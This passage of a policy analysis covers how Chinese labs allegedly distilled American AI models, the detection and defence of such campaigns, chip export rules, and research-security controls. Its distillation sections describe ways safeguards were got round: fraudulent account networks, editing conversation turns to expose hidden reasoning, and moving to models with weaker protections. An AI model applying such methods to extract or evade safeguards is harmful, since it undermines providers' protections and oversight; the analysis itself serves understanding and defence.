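Distillation works because a model's answers can also serve as training examples. A lab collects answers from a stronger model (the "teacher"), throws out the bad ones, for instance by running any code they contain to see whether it works, and trains its own model (the "student") to imitate the rest.

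The most valuable replies include the teacher's reasoning. A student trained on the steps of a hard maths solution can learn the method, which it would have to work out for itself if it had only the answer. This is why developers usually hide or summarise their models' full reasoning, and why distillers try to get the model to write it out. A lab can also have the teacher score the student's attempts, then reward the student for those that score highly.

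Adversarial distillation does not have to look suspicious. In Senate testimony, the AI policy researcher Toner (2026) explained that AI companies and researchers commonly use distillation to make training data, and that people in the field largely accept this when the new model will not compete with the old one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* that each common method also has harmless uses. For example, a university might request 50,000 worked solutions to study how students go wrong, and a rival lab might send the same requests to train a competing model.

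Developers therefore look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is building a training set.

Counting requests per account would reveal little. *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a June 2026 letter to two US senators, described 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June through about 25,000 fake accounts, which it linked to Alibaba. That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an office worker could easily reach.

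### Anthropic's findings on Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic published its first counts, reporting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September it reported further campaigns by seven Chinese labs.

| Developer | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
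| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Ran a reseller through a shell company; no count |
| SenseTime | Not named | Bought records of other people's exchanges; no count |

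Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Zhipu rotated through 273 accounts over ten days, and Xiaomi used more than 1,500.

The rise since February may partly reflect better detection. The counts also include exchanges that were not training examples. Alibaba used Claude to help build its research infrastructure, and Zhipu used it mostly to clean up data it had already collected.

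Some of the exchanges came from the labs' own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and returned Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. One user, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, thought Kimi was analysing surveillance footage of someone in Chengdu. DeepSeek relayed requests from someone working with data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry. If Anthropic is right, people who would be among the first excluded under any restrictions were using an American model without knowing it.

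Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular labs with "high confidence". Its February evidence included IP addresses, account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Outsiders cannot check most of this, and Anthropic competes with these labs and campaigns for tighter controls. OpenAI's separate suspicions about Alibaba make Anthropic's claim about Alibaba more credible.

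DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly responded to the February allegations when TechInformed covered them, and Alibaba had not commented on the June letter by July. Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, gave the fullest Chinese reply in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). He called distillation a widely used industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it.

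Tian is right that the technique is common, but that does not answer the charge of using false accounts to get around a ban. American developers can also be accused of hypocrisy, since Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. That is relevant to who has behaved badly, but not to how much capability reached the Chinese labs.

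### How much distillation contributes

Published experiments show that distillation can teach particular skills very efficiently. DeepSeek reported in its January 2025 R1 paper that it had trained several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American maths competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by large-scale trial and error, without examples from R1, it solved 47%.

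At its peak, Alibaba's campaign collected 800,000 exchanges in under seven hours. The count is only a rough measure of how much was transferred, since one exchange may be a single step in a long programming task, but it suggests that a developer has to catch a campaign within days to prevent much of the transfer.

Earlier research found clear limits to distillation. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. The models copied ChatGPT's confident style well enough to impress human raters, but they closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks the examples did not cover. This is compatible with DeepSeek's result, because DeepSeek started with a stronger model and trained it on worked reasoning. Distillation seems to help most when the student model is already strong.

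Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from distilling on fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected. It also found that a distilled model can become more capable in dangerous areas of biology and hacking even when the examples barely mention them, because general reasoning carries over. The distilled model does not inherit the safeguards of the model it learned from. Anthropic gives no figures for these results, so the size of the effects is unclear.

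In February Anthropic went further and argued that Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. If so, some of the progress that critics cite as proof that chip controls have failed came from hosted access to those models. Anthropic's argument is plausible for some labs but weak for DeepSeek, at least on the evidence Anthropic had then. It had counted about 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges, far fewer than the examples DeepSeek had generated for itself a year earlier, though it may have missed many more.

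Distillation mostly helps a developer catch up with the leader rather than overtake it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A leader's advantage may therefore begin to shrink on the day its model goes on sale.

### Defences and cooperation between rivals

A developer can protect a model by selling it to fewer people. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos, which only selected partners can use. But a company that did this with every model would give up most of its customers.

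Other defences make the answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, which also gives honest programmers less information about why it made a mistake. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that led to the model's reasoning. Distillers used such edits to expose the reasoning, but ordinary developers might make them to shorten a long conversation and save money.

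Strong defences at one company can send distillers to another. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of the safeguards, then switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model, whose protections Zhipu's staff considered weaker.

Companies can reduce this problem by warning each other. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up an agreement for this in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says members share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect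 distillation.

If Anthropic finds a group of fake accounts, for example, it can tell Google which payment details and internet addresses they used, and Google can check its own accounts for them. The companies can do this without agreeing on whom to exclude. Google can act on the warning and still sell to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary.

Competition law limits how far AI companies can cooperate, since rivals that jointly refused a customer might be accused of an illegal boycott. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), the director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee in June that companies needed clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets them share. According to its *Progress Update*, the Forum also plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Every current member is American, so a distiller could still use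 a French or South Korean model that the group does not monitor.

Several analysts want the US government to do more. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) called the companies' cooperation a strong first step but argued for more explicit government oversight. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls industry defences necessary but insufficient. Just Security adds that the government has its own interest in keeping copied capabilities out of Chinese military systems, whatever happens to the companies' profits.

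Congress discussed distillation in hearings in April and June 2026. Neither the San Francisco Declaration nor BIS's new chip rule, both from November, stops Chinese companies from buying an American model's answers.

### Nvidia's sales to China

The conflict between earning revenue and denying adversaries access is sharper for chips, because a seller cannot switch off a chip after selling it, as it can a customer's account. US policy on Nvidia's sales to China changed repeatedly within a year.

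In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. In July the government said it would grant licences after all. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales in China.

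That December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. By BIS's measure of processing performance, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS would consider applications to sell the chips case by case instead of presuming that it should refuse them. Nvidia would have to show that the sales did not leave American customers short, and it could ship China no more than half as much computing power as it sold to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States would test the chips, and buyers would have to prevent unauthorised remote use.

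The government collects its 25% through a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing. This avoids a problem with the earlier arrangement, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The tariff also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. If Nvidia sold $10 billion worth of H200s to China, the Treasury would receive about $2.5 billion, and it would lose further revenue if the government later stopped the sales.

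The January rule made sales possible but did not guarantee them, because Nvidia needs a licence from Washington and its customers need Beijing to tolerate their purchases. Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying the H200, so in practice both governments have been restricting the same trade.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also rent computing power in another country. Renting is less risky for the coalition than selling the chips, because they stay outside China and their owner can end the contract. But the data-centre operator may know little about its customer's work. It can see how many chips the customer uses and for how long, while the customer's code and data usually stay private.

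The November 2026 limit on unlicensed rentals to Chinese companies is roughly 750 Nvidia H100s. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for a well-run training job, 750 of them would perform 3 × 10¹⁷. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the old threshold for controlling model weights, would take more than ten years.

Distillation needs far less computing power if the lab already has a good model. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, or four billion tokens in all, would take 1.2 × 10²² operations by the rule of six operations per weight per token. The same 750 chips could finish in about 11 hours.

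Chip controls are unlikely to stop a well-equipped lab from training on answers it has already collected. This qualifies one of Anthropic's arguments for the controls, that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. A lab does need many chips to build a strong student model, run repeated experiments, and later improve the model by trial and error.

### Whether sales preserve dependence

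Supporters of selling to China argue that refusing to do so pushes it to manage without American suppliers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that Huawei gains the Chinese market when the United States imposes export controls. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough to keep its developers hooked on American technology, but hold back the best chips.

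The argument rests largely on software. AI developers have programmed Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of software tools, for well over a decade. A lab that switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and test much of its code, and its engineers have to learn new tools. Each year that Chinese labs keep buying from Nvidia, Huawei loses revenue and the chance to learn from the most demanding customers.

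Beijing's reluctance to let its labs buy the H200 suggests that it takes this danger seriously. It also shows the weakness in the plan. A government that foresees the dependence can limit purchases, or allow just enough to cover a shortage while domestic factories catch up. China would then get the computing power when it most needed it, and Huawei would still be protected from foreign competition for its customers.

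Chinese dependence on American chips gives the United States leverage only if it is prepared to stop selling them. Each time it stops, Chinese buyers have more reason to prepare for the next cutoff. The 2025 reversals on H20 sales probably strengthened the case for buying Huawei's chips more than consistently allowing or banning sales would have.

The dependence argument is even weaker for hosted models. In June 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to block its API in China, Chinese AI companies moved quickly to win over its users there, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah (2024). Switching to another hosted model can be as simple as changing a few lines of code and testing the results, so a Chinese customer that relies on an American model could leave within weeks and keep all the output it had paid for.

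## Published research and the movement of researchers

Chinese labs can read American papers without an account or an advanced chip. Export law in the United States and allied countries does not restrict most published research, so governments worried about what rivals learn have turned to controls on visas and grants. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies have started publishing less, mostly for commercial reasons.

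### What export law leaves free

American export regulations do not cover information that anyone can freely obtain and share. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the rule, counts a paper as published if it is in a public library, on an open website or part of an open conference. The exclusion also covers drafts, so a Stanford researcher who intends to publish a paper can send it to a co-author in Beijing or an editor in London without a licence. An example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applies the same principle to research in a field where exports to every country except Canada need a licence.

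BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* sets out a related exclusion for fundamental research, meaning research intended for open publication. Companies and universities can both use the exclusion, but it stops covering any result they decide to keep secret. For example, export law does not apply to a paper in which Google publishes a new training method. But Google may need a licence to share the method abroad if it keeps it as a trade secret, depending on whether BIS has listed the technology or restricted the recipient. BIS could therefore control more of AI companies' research if they published less of it.

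BIS has confirmed that the Entity List's licence requirements do not apply to a collaboration limited to fundamental research, so listed organisations can still take part in open research. For example, the United States listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit institute, in March 2025, but an American professor can still write an open paper with one of its scientists. Sending that scientist a chip or unpublished software could require a licence.

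The rule on publication makes exceptions for some encryption software and for gun files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a frame or receiver. The gun exception is a possible model for AI because it covers these files but not text that explains how to make the parts. Such an exception would be hard to enforce once thousands of people had copied a file.

Allied rules come mostly from the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempts technology in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. Global Affairs Canada repeats this wording in its export guide, and the Australian Government's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021) has similar exemptions.

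"Basic scientific research" is narrower than the American term. Wassenaar defines it as work that mainly seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and has no specific practical aim, but much AI research has an obvious one, such as making training cheaper. British universities and their government have disagreed about which research qualifies. The University of Manchester's *What can be exempt from export controls?* tells staff that officials no longer exempt technology just because it is at an early stage of development.

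In 2012 the Dutch government relied on this narrower wording to require the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing his work on how H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier applied under protest and got the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin published a similar study in 2012 without an export licence. Some allies may therefore have more legal power than the United States to block a paper's publication.

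### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

A debate about the Soviet Union strongly influenced the American exclusions. In the early 1980s, Reagan administration officials feared that the Soviets were learning too much from American universities. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report, found that the Soviet Union had obtained a lot of American technology but that very little of it came from universities and open science. The panel received no documented case of open scientific communication directly causing a serious loss.

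Corson's panel worried more about know-how than about published results. According to the National Academies, people rarely pass on know-how effectively in writing or brief conversation, because learning it takes long, hands-on work. A published principle of chipmaking is of little practical use without the recipe for making the chip. On this reasoning, a visitor who spends a year in a laboratory poses a greater risk than a published paper.

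The panel also thought that secrecy would slow American science. Researchers would find errors later and miss useful ideas from other fields, and the best might avoid restricted subjects altogether. As an example of the benefits of openness, the panel cited the transistor. Its inventors' knowledge spread freely in the early 1950s and helped the United States build a dominant electronics industry. The panel preferred a strategy it called "security by accomplishment".

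It did accept some restrictions, but only on research that met four conditions. They are still a useful test for AI.

| Corson's condition | Does a new method of training AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The technology is developing rapidly and reaches practical use quickly | Yes. Developers can adopt a method within months |
| It has direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques | Usually. Training is how developers produce a dual-use product |
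| The adversary would gain a significant military benefit in the near term | Sometimes. Better hacking skills would qualify more easily than better translation |
| The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls | Rarely for long. Chinese labs do leading research of their own |

For the few unclassified projects that met all four criteria, the panel suggested contracts that would exclude certain foreign nationals from government-funded work and give the funding agency 60 days to request, but not order, changes to a paper. The panel recommended against using export rules for this purpose.

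Two of the panel's assumptions fit China badly. The panel thought that Soviet weapons designers were too conservative to make quick use of new science, and that more science flowed to the Soviet Union than came back. Chinese companies adopt new AI methods quickly, which makes openness riskier. But China also produces much more research that Americans want to read than the Soviet Union did. Stanford HAI counts 41 Chinese papers among the 100 most cited in AI in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. The United States would therefore lose more from a breakdown in exchange than it would have in 1982.

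President Reagan turned much of the report into policy in September 1985 with NSDD-189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive required agencies to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the agency was to classify the research. It had to decide whether to classify before awarding the grant, so researchers would know the terms before they started.

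The directive still allows other restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", which *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described as a loophole. It covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it does not apply to OpenAI's research on its next model, which investors and customers pay for.

### What the encryption cases decided

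The government has much stronger power over information about nuclear weapons under the Atomic Energy Act, and no comparable law covers AI. The Corson report noted that the act gives the government a unique legal basis for controlling such information. In 1979 the government used the act to get a court order stopping the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

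Encryption is a closer comparison because it involves software that people write, share and run. In the early 1990s American export rules treated strong encryption software as a munition. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export *Applied Cryptography*, a book with encryption code printed in it, but not a floppy disk containing the same code. Karn sued, and a federal judge ruled against him in 1996.

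Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley, had more success when he sued in 1995 for the right to publish it without a licence. In May 1999 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one in his favour. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much freedom to block this speech before publication. The court withdrew the ruling a few months later so that more of its judges could hear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003 without finally deciding the main question.

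Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. In April 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code. But it did not decide whether the government could require a licence, and it sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules.

The common summary of these cases, that code is speech, is roughly right for source code in the Sixth Circuit, but the cases did not establish that the government can never control code. BIS still regulates some published encryption software, although it has made publication much easier.

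A paper explaining a training method in English should have at least as much protection as source code. Model weights probably have less. The judges in the encryption cases relied on programmers' ability to read source code and learn from it, but almost nobody could learn anything by reading the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. A developer could answer that publishing the weights lets other researchers study the model, but those cases do not settle whether that is enough to earn the same protection.

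### From Google's papers to DeepSeek's models

One method that spread from the United States to China is the "mixture of experts". An ordinary language model uses all its weights for every token. In a mixture of experts, parts of the model consist of many smaller networks, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have many more weights without a proportional increase in computing power.

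| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Noam Shazeer and colleagues, mostly at Google, publish a version for large language models |
| June 2020 | Google publishes GShard, which it uses to train a translation model with 600 billion weights |
| January 2021 | Google describes the Switch Transformer, with up to 1.6 trillion weights |
| March 2021 | Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing release FastMoE, open software for training such models on ordinary graphics chips |
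| June 2021 | BAAI announces Wu Dao 2.0, which has 1.75 trillion weights and was trained with FastMoE |
| January 2024 | DeepSeek publishes its own variant, with many smaller experts |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, which has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token |

Google published the idea behind its Switch Transformer but withheld the code, which delayed BAAI by a few months. Google's system depended heavily on its in-house chips and software, so the Tsinghua researchers wrote a replacement. BAAI announced its model less than five months after Google's paper.

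Copying a method is easier than using it well. Wu Dao 2.0 had more weights than Google's model but much less lasting influence than DeepSeek's V3, which came almost eight years after the first Google paper. By then American chip controls had made computing power scarce in China, so a method from American papers that reduced the need for it was particularly valuable. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, at six per active weight per token. A model of the same size that used all its weights would have needed 18 times as many operations, but it would probably have been a better model too, so the real saving was smaller.

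American companies have also used ideas from research done in China. In December 2015 researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing described residual connections, which make very deep networks easier to train. In June 2017 Google used them in the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In April 2021 Su Jianlin and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, published a way to represent the order of words in a text. Google used it in its PaLM model a year later, and Meta used it in Llama in 2023. If a coalition ended this exchange, its members would have to discover the next such idea themselves or do without it.

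### How much the two countries' researchers work together

Direct collaboration between American and Chinese AI researchers is fairly rare. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) describes WIRED magazine's analysis of more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 3% of them, roughly 150, had authors from both American and Chinese institutions. Researchers more often use models from the other country. More than 100 papers from Chinese institutions relied on Meta's Llama, and more than 60 with American authors used Alibaba's Qwen.

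Banning joint papers would therefore affect little of the research, and people in China could still read the other 97%. A ban would mainly reduce personal contact, which Corson's panel thought was how know-how travelled. The United States would lose information too, since American researchers learn from their co-authors what Chinese labs are working on.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the share of machine-learning papers with international co-authors fell between 2020 and 2024, and attributes this partly to less collaboration between the United States and China. It also cites an earlier Stanford count in which the two countries' joint AI publications roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. The timing fits a political explanation, but the pandemic also kept researchers at home during this period.

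Citations suggest that Chinese researchers follow American research more closely than American researchers follow Chinese research. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) found that, across scientific fields, Chinese researchers' tendency to cite American work far exceeds the reverse. But Stanford HAI reports that American AI patent filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less. Neither kind of citation is a good measure of the value of what a reader learned. Patent citations also lag behind developments in AI, because most AI patents take two to three years to receive their first citation.

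Allied countries differ in how closely their AI researchers are tied to the United States and China. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) traced collaboration and citations from 2000 to 2021. It found that Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while Japan, Canada, Australia and France built closer ties with both. Japan's ties with China grew faster than its ties with the United States. A joint limit on research with China would therefore disrupt more of Japan's recent work than Britain's, unless the pattern has changed a lot since 2021.

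### What the leading companies withhold

Companies now withhold much of the information that governments have avoided restricting. According to Stanford HAI, about half of notable models came with open-source training code in 2020, but only four of 95 did in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the size of the training data and the length of training for several of their largest models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in a year, the newsletter Analytics Drift reports.

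Some companies also delay publishing papers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A coalition might be trying to protect a lead of about six months, so a delay of that length could matter if rivals do not discover a paper's methods themselves.

Competitors sometimes catch up with a method that its developer keeps secret. OpenAI announced its o1 model on 12 September 2024. It had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, but it did not publish the method and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with comparable results on several tests, and described its training. China had caught up with OpenAI's secret method about as fast as it had adopted Google's published one in 2021.

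The comparison is rough because Chinese labs were much stronger by 2024 and had learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, which is often the most useful thing to know. OpenAI had also been developing the approach before announcing it. Secrecy probably delays competitors longer before a product goes on sale than afterwards.

A lab that reads only public papers can also learn much of what the companies keep to themselves. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit that publishes its data and code. xAI's Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many weights, but OLMo gets comparable results on several benchmarks, largely because the institute carefully selected and cleaned its training data. OLMo may still be weaker than Grok 4 overall.

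Companies that keep their research secret also withhold it from allied universities. Alibaba has more engineers who could rediscover an unpublished training method than a university in Toronto does, so commercial secrecy may hold back allied academics more than the main Chinese developers.

Limits on publication make safety research harder to check. If a company reports that its model does not deceive its users, outsiders cannot judge the claim without knowing how the company trained and tested the model. Corson's argument about errors applies here with higher stakes, because a mistake in an unpublished test could stay hidden until the model fails in use.

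Some safety research also improves products. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They partly wanted AI to pursue goals that people find hard to specify. Five years later OpenAI used a later version of the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, and Chinese developers have used it in their own chatbots. Publishing the method gave safety researchers one of their most important tools, but it also helped companies across the industry improve their products.

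The best candidates for secrecy are narrow, practical results, such as a set of training examples that makes a model much better at breaking into computers. Outsiders may not soon discover such results themselves, and allied scientists lose little without them. There is less reason to keep general ideas secret, because other researchers are likely to reach them anyway. The case for publishing is even stronger for ways to detect or prevent dangerous behaviour.

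Governments could review a few sensitive papers before publication. By 1982, cryptographers were voluntarily sending papers to the National Security Agency before publication, and the agency could negotiate changes. Corson's panel doubted that this would suit most other fields. BIS's current rule allows such reviews, since research that authors voluntarily submit still counts as intended for publication once they release it in line with the review.

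The number of papers would make review difficult. NeurIPS alone received 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to KrASIA. Spending an hour on a first reading of each would occupy about 12 people full-time for a year. Reviewing only the papers of five or six leading companies would be easier, but those companies already keep much of their most valuable work secret.

### Controls on people and grants

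Most governments have examined who works on a project and who funds it rather than restricting published papers. Some of their rules depend on nationality, others on past employment or current ties.

| Government | Whom it checks | What they can lose |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chinese graduate students and researchers with past or present ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of using civilian science for its armed forces | A student or exchange visa |
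| United States | Researchers who belong to foreign recruitment programmes that the government considers malign | Eligibility for federal research funding |
| United Kingdom | Postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects, except nationals of close partners such as the United States, Japan and EU countries | Clearance to study or do research |
| Canada | Teams in sensitive fields that include someone with current ties to a listed foreign institution | A federal grant |
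| European Union | Organisations from outside the EU and selected partner countries, in some parts of its research programme | A place in the project |

The American visa rule of May 2020 is hard for applicants to predict because the State Department has never published a list of the institutions it covers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated in 2021 that the rule could keep out between 3,000 and 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year. The rule does not cover work visas, so a lab can still hire a Chinese engineer with the same background who gets one, subject to the rules on deemed exports.

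Britain vets the applicant and the proposed research together under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which the government extended from students to researchers in 2021. The Guardian reported that Britain rejected 1,104 Chinese scientists and postgraduates under the scheme in 2022, up from 128 in 2020. Some of that increase may reflect the sharp rise in applications after the extension.

Canada has the clearest rule. Since May 2024 it has published a list of sensitive research areas, which includes AI, and a list of about 100 institutions, most of them in China and the rest in Iran and Russia. A professor can check both lists before applying for a grant. Someone who used to work at a listed institution can join the project after cutting ties with that institution, whereas the American visa rule could still exclude them. But a military institute can also check the list and send its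 researchers through a university that is not on it.

The EU has less control over researchers' movement because its member states control most visas. In May 2024 the member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security, which names no country and asks universities and funders to assess risks. The EU can be stricter with its own money. Horizon Europe, its main research programme, excludes organisations based in China from "innovation actions", which are projects close to the market. The EU can also reserve strategic projects for member states and chosen partners. This power is meant to protect European technology, but a 2021 European Commission proposal to use it nearly excluded Britain, Switzerland and Israel, all friendly countries with strong laboratories, from some quantum and space research.

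None of these rules deals well with theft by an employee. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while working with Chinese technology companies. Limiting who can open sensitive files, and flagging anyone who copies thousands of pages, would do more to prevent such theft than checking someone's university.

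### Freer exchange inside AUKUS

Australia, Britain and the United States have gone furthest in easing exchange among allies while tightening controls on everyone else. Their security pact, AUKUS, began in 2021 with a plan for nuclear-powered submarines and also covers joint work on military AI. Since September 2024, an American exemption has let approved organisations in the three countries exchange many controlled military items without individual licences. The exemption does not cover the most sensitive technologies.

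Australia and Britain first had to satisfy the United States that their export controls were comparable to its own. Australia passed the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act in March 2024, partly to meet this requirement. Australian law had previously focused on technology leaving the country. The act also made it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to give certain foreigners controlled technology inside Australia without a permit.

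Suppose a robotics laboratory in Melbourne uses a controlled navigation system. The laboratory can share the technical details without a permit with a British colleague or with citizens of 25 other countries, including Japan and Germany, but it needs a permit to share them with a doctoral student from China or Indonesia. Although Indonesia is not an adversary of Australia, its students face the same check as Chinese students because Indonesia is not on the list of exempt countries.

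Universities worried that the law would make ordinary research a crime, and the government added an exemption for fundamental research. The changes mainly benefit defence companies. Australia's government estimated that the changes would remove the need for about 900 Australian permits a year, covering trade worth about A$5 billion.

AUKUS has little direct effect on commercial AI, since companies do not need a licence to share a model that no government has put on a control list. It is more useful as a template for a coalition that did list some model weights or training methods. The coalition could let approved laboratories in member countries share them freely if those countries imposed similar controls on outsiders. The template would be hard to extend, because three close intelligence partners took three years to get from the pact to the exemption, and a coalition with any influence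 over chipmaking would also need Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

### Losing foreign researchers

The United States has driven out a valuable researcher before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950, American officials accused him of being a communist and revoked his security clearance. After five years under partial house arrest, he went to China and led the development of its first missiles. His case shows that a single mistaken restriction can do great harm, although one case can't establish the average effect of restrictions.

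More systematic evidence also suggests that broad restrictions would mostly exclude people who would have stayed in the United States. CSET found that about 90% of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 were still in the country in 2017. At that rate, a visa rule that turned away 100 such students would prevent about ten from taking their skills back to China and deprive the United States of about 90 who would have stayed. The trade-off would be better for a rule aimed only at people with military ties, who may be more likely to return. The stay rate may also have fallen since 2017.

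Enforcement can drive away people whom no rule excludes. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which prosecuted people for economic espionage but also academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Many of these researchers may never leave, but a scientist who stays and stops applying for government grants still does less of the work that the government wants.

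The United States still attracts slightly more AI researchers than it loses. Stanford HAI's measure of net arrivals, a 12-month average, fell from a peak of about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. American allies do not seem to be gaining these researchers instead, since Canada and Germany both lost slightly more than they gained in 2025. The data leave out China, so they cannot show how many researchers went there.

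Other counts suggest that China no longer has to rely on its scientists returning from abroad. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, with Peking and Tsinghua universities the top-ranked workplaces. The underlying Carnegie Endowment study, *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, found that China and the United States were extending their lead in top talent while Europe faltered. KrASIA reports that Tsinghua was the most common affiliation among authors with accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025, ahead of Google.

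DeepSeek is a good example of what a locally trained workforce can do. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the backgrounds of about 200 of its researchers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time in the United States. Tighter American visa rules would not have affected the first group. They might have kept some of the second group from learning in American laboratories, but the United States could also have tried to persuade those researchers to stay.

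## Open-weight models and China as a supplier

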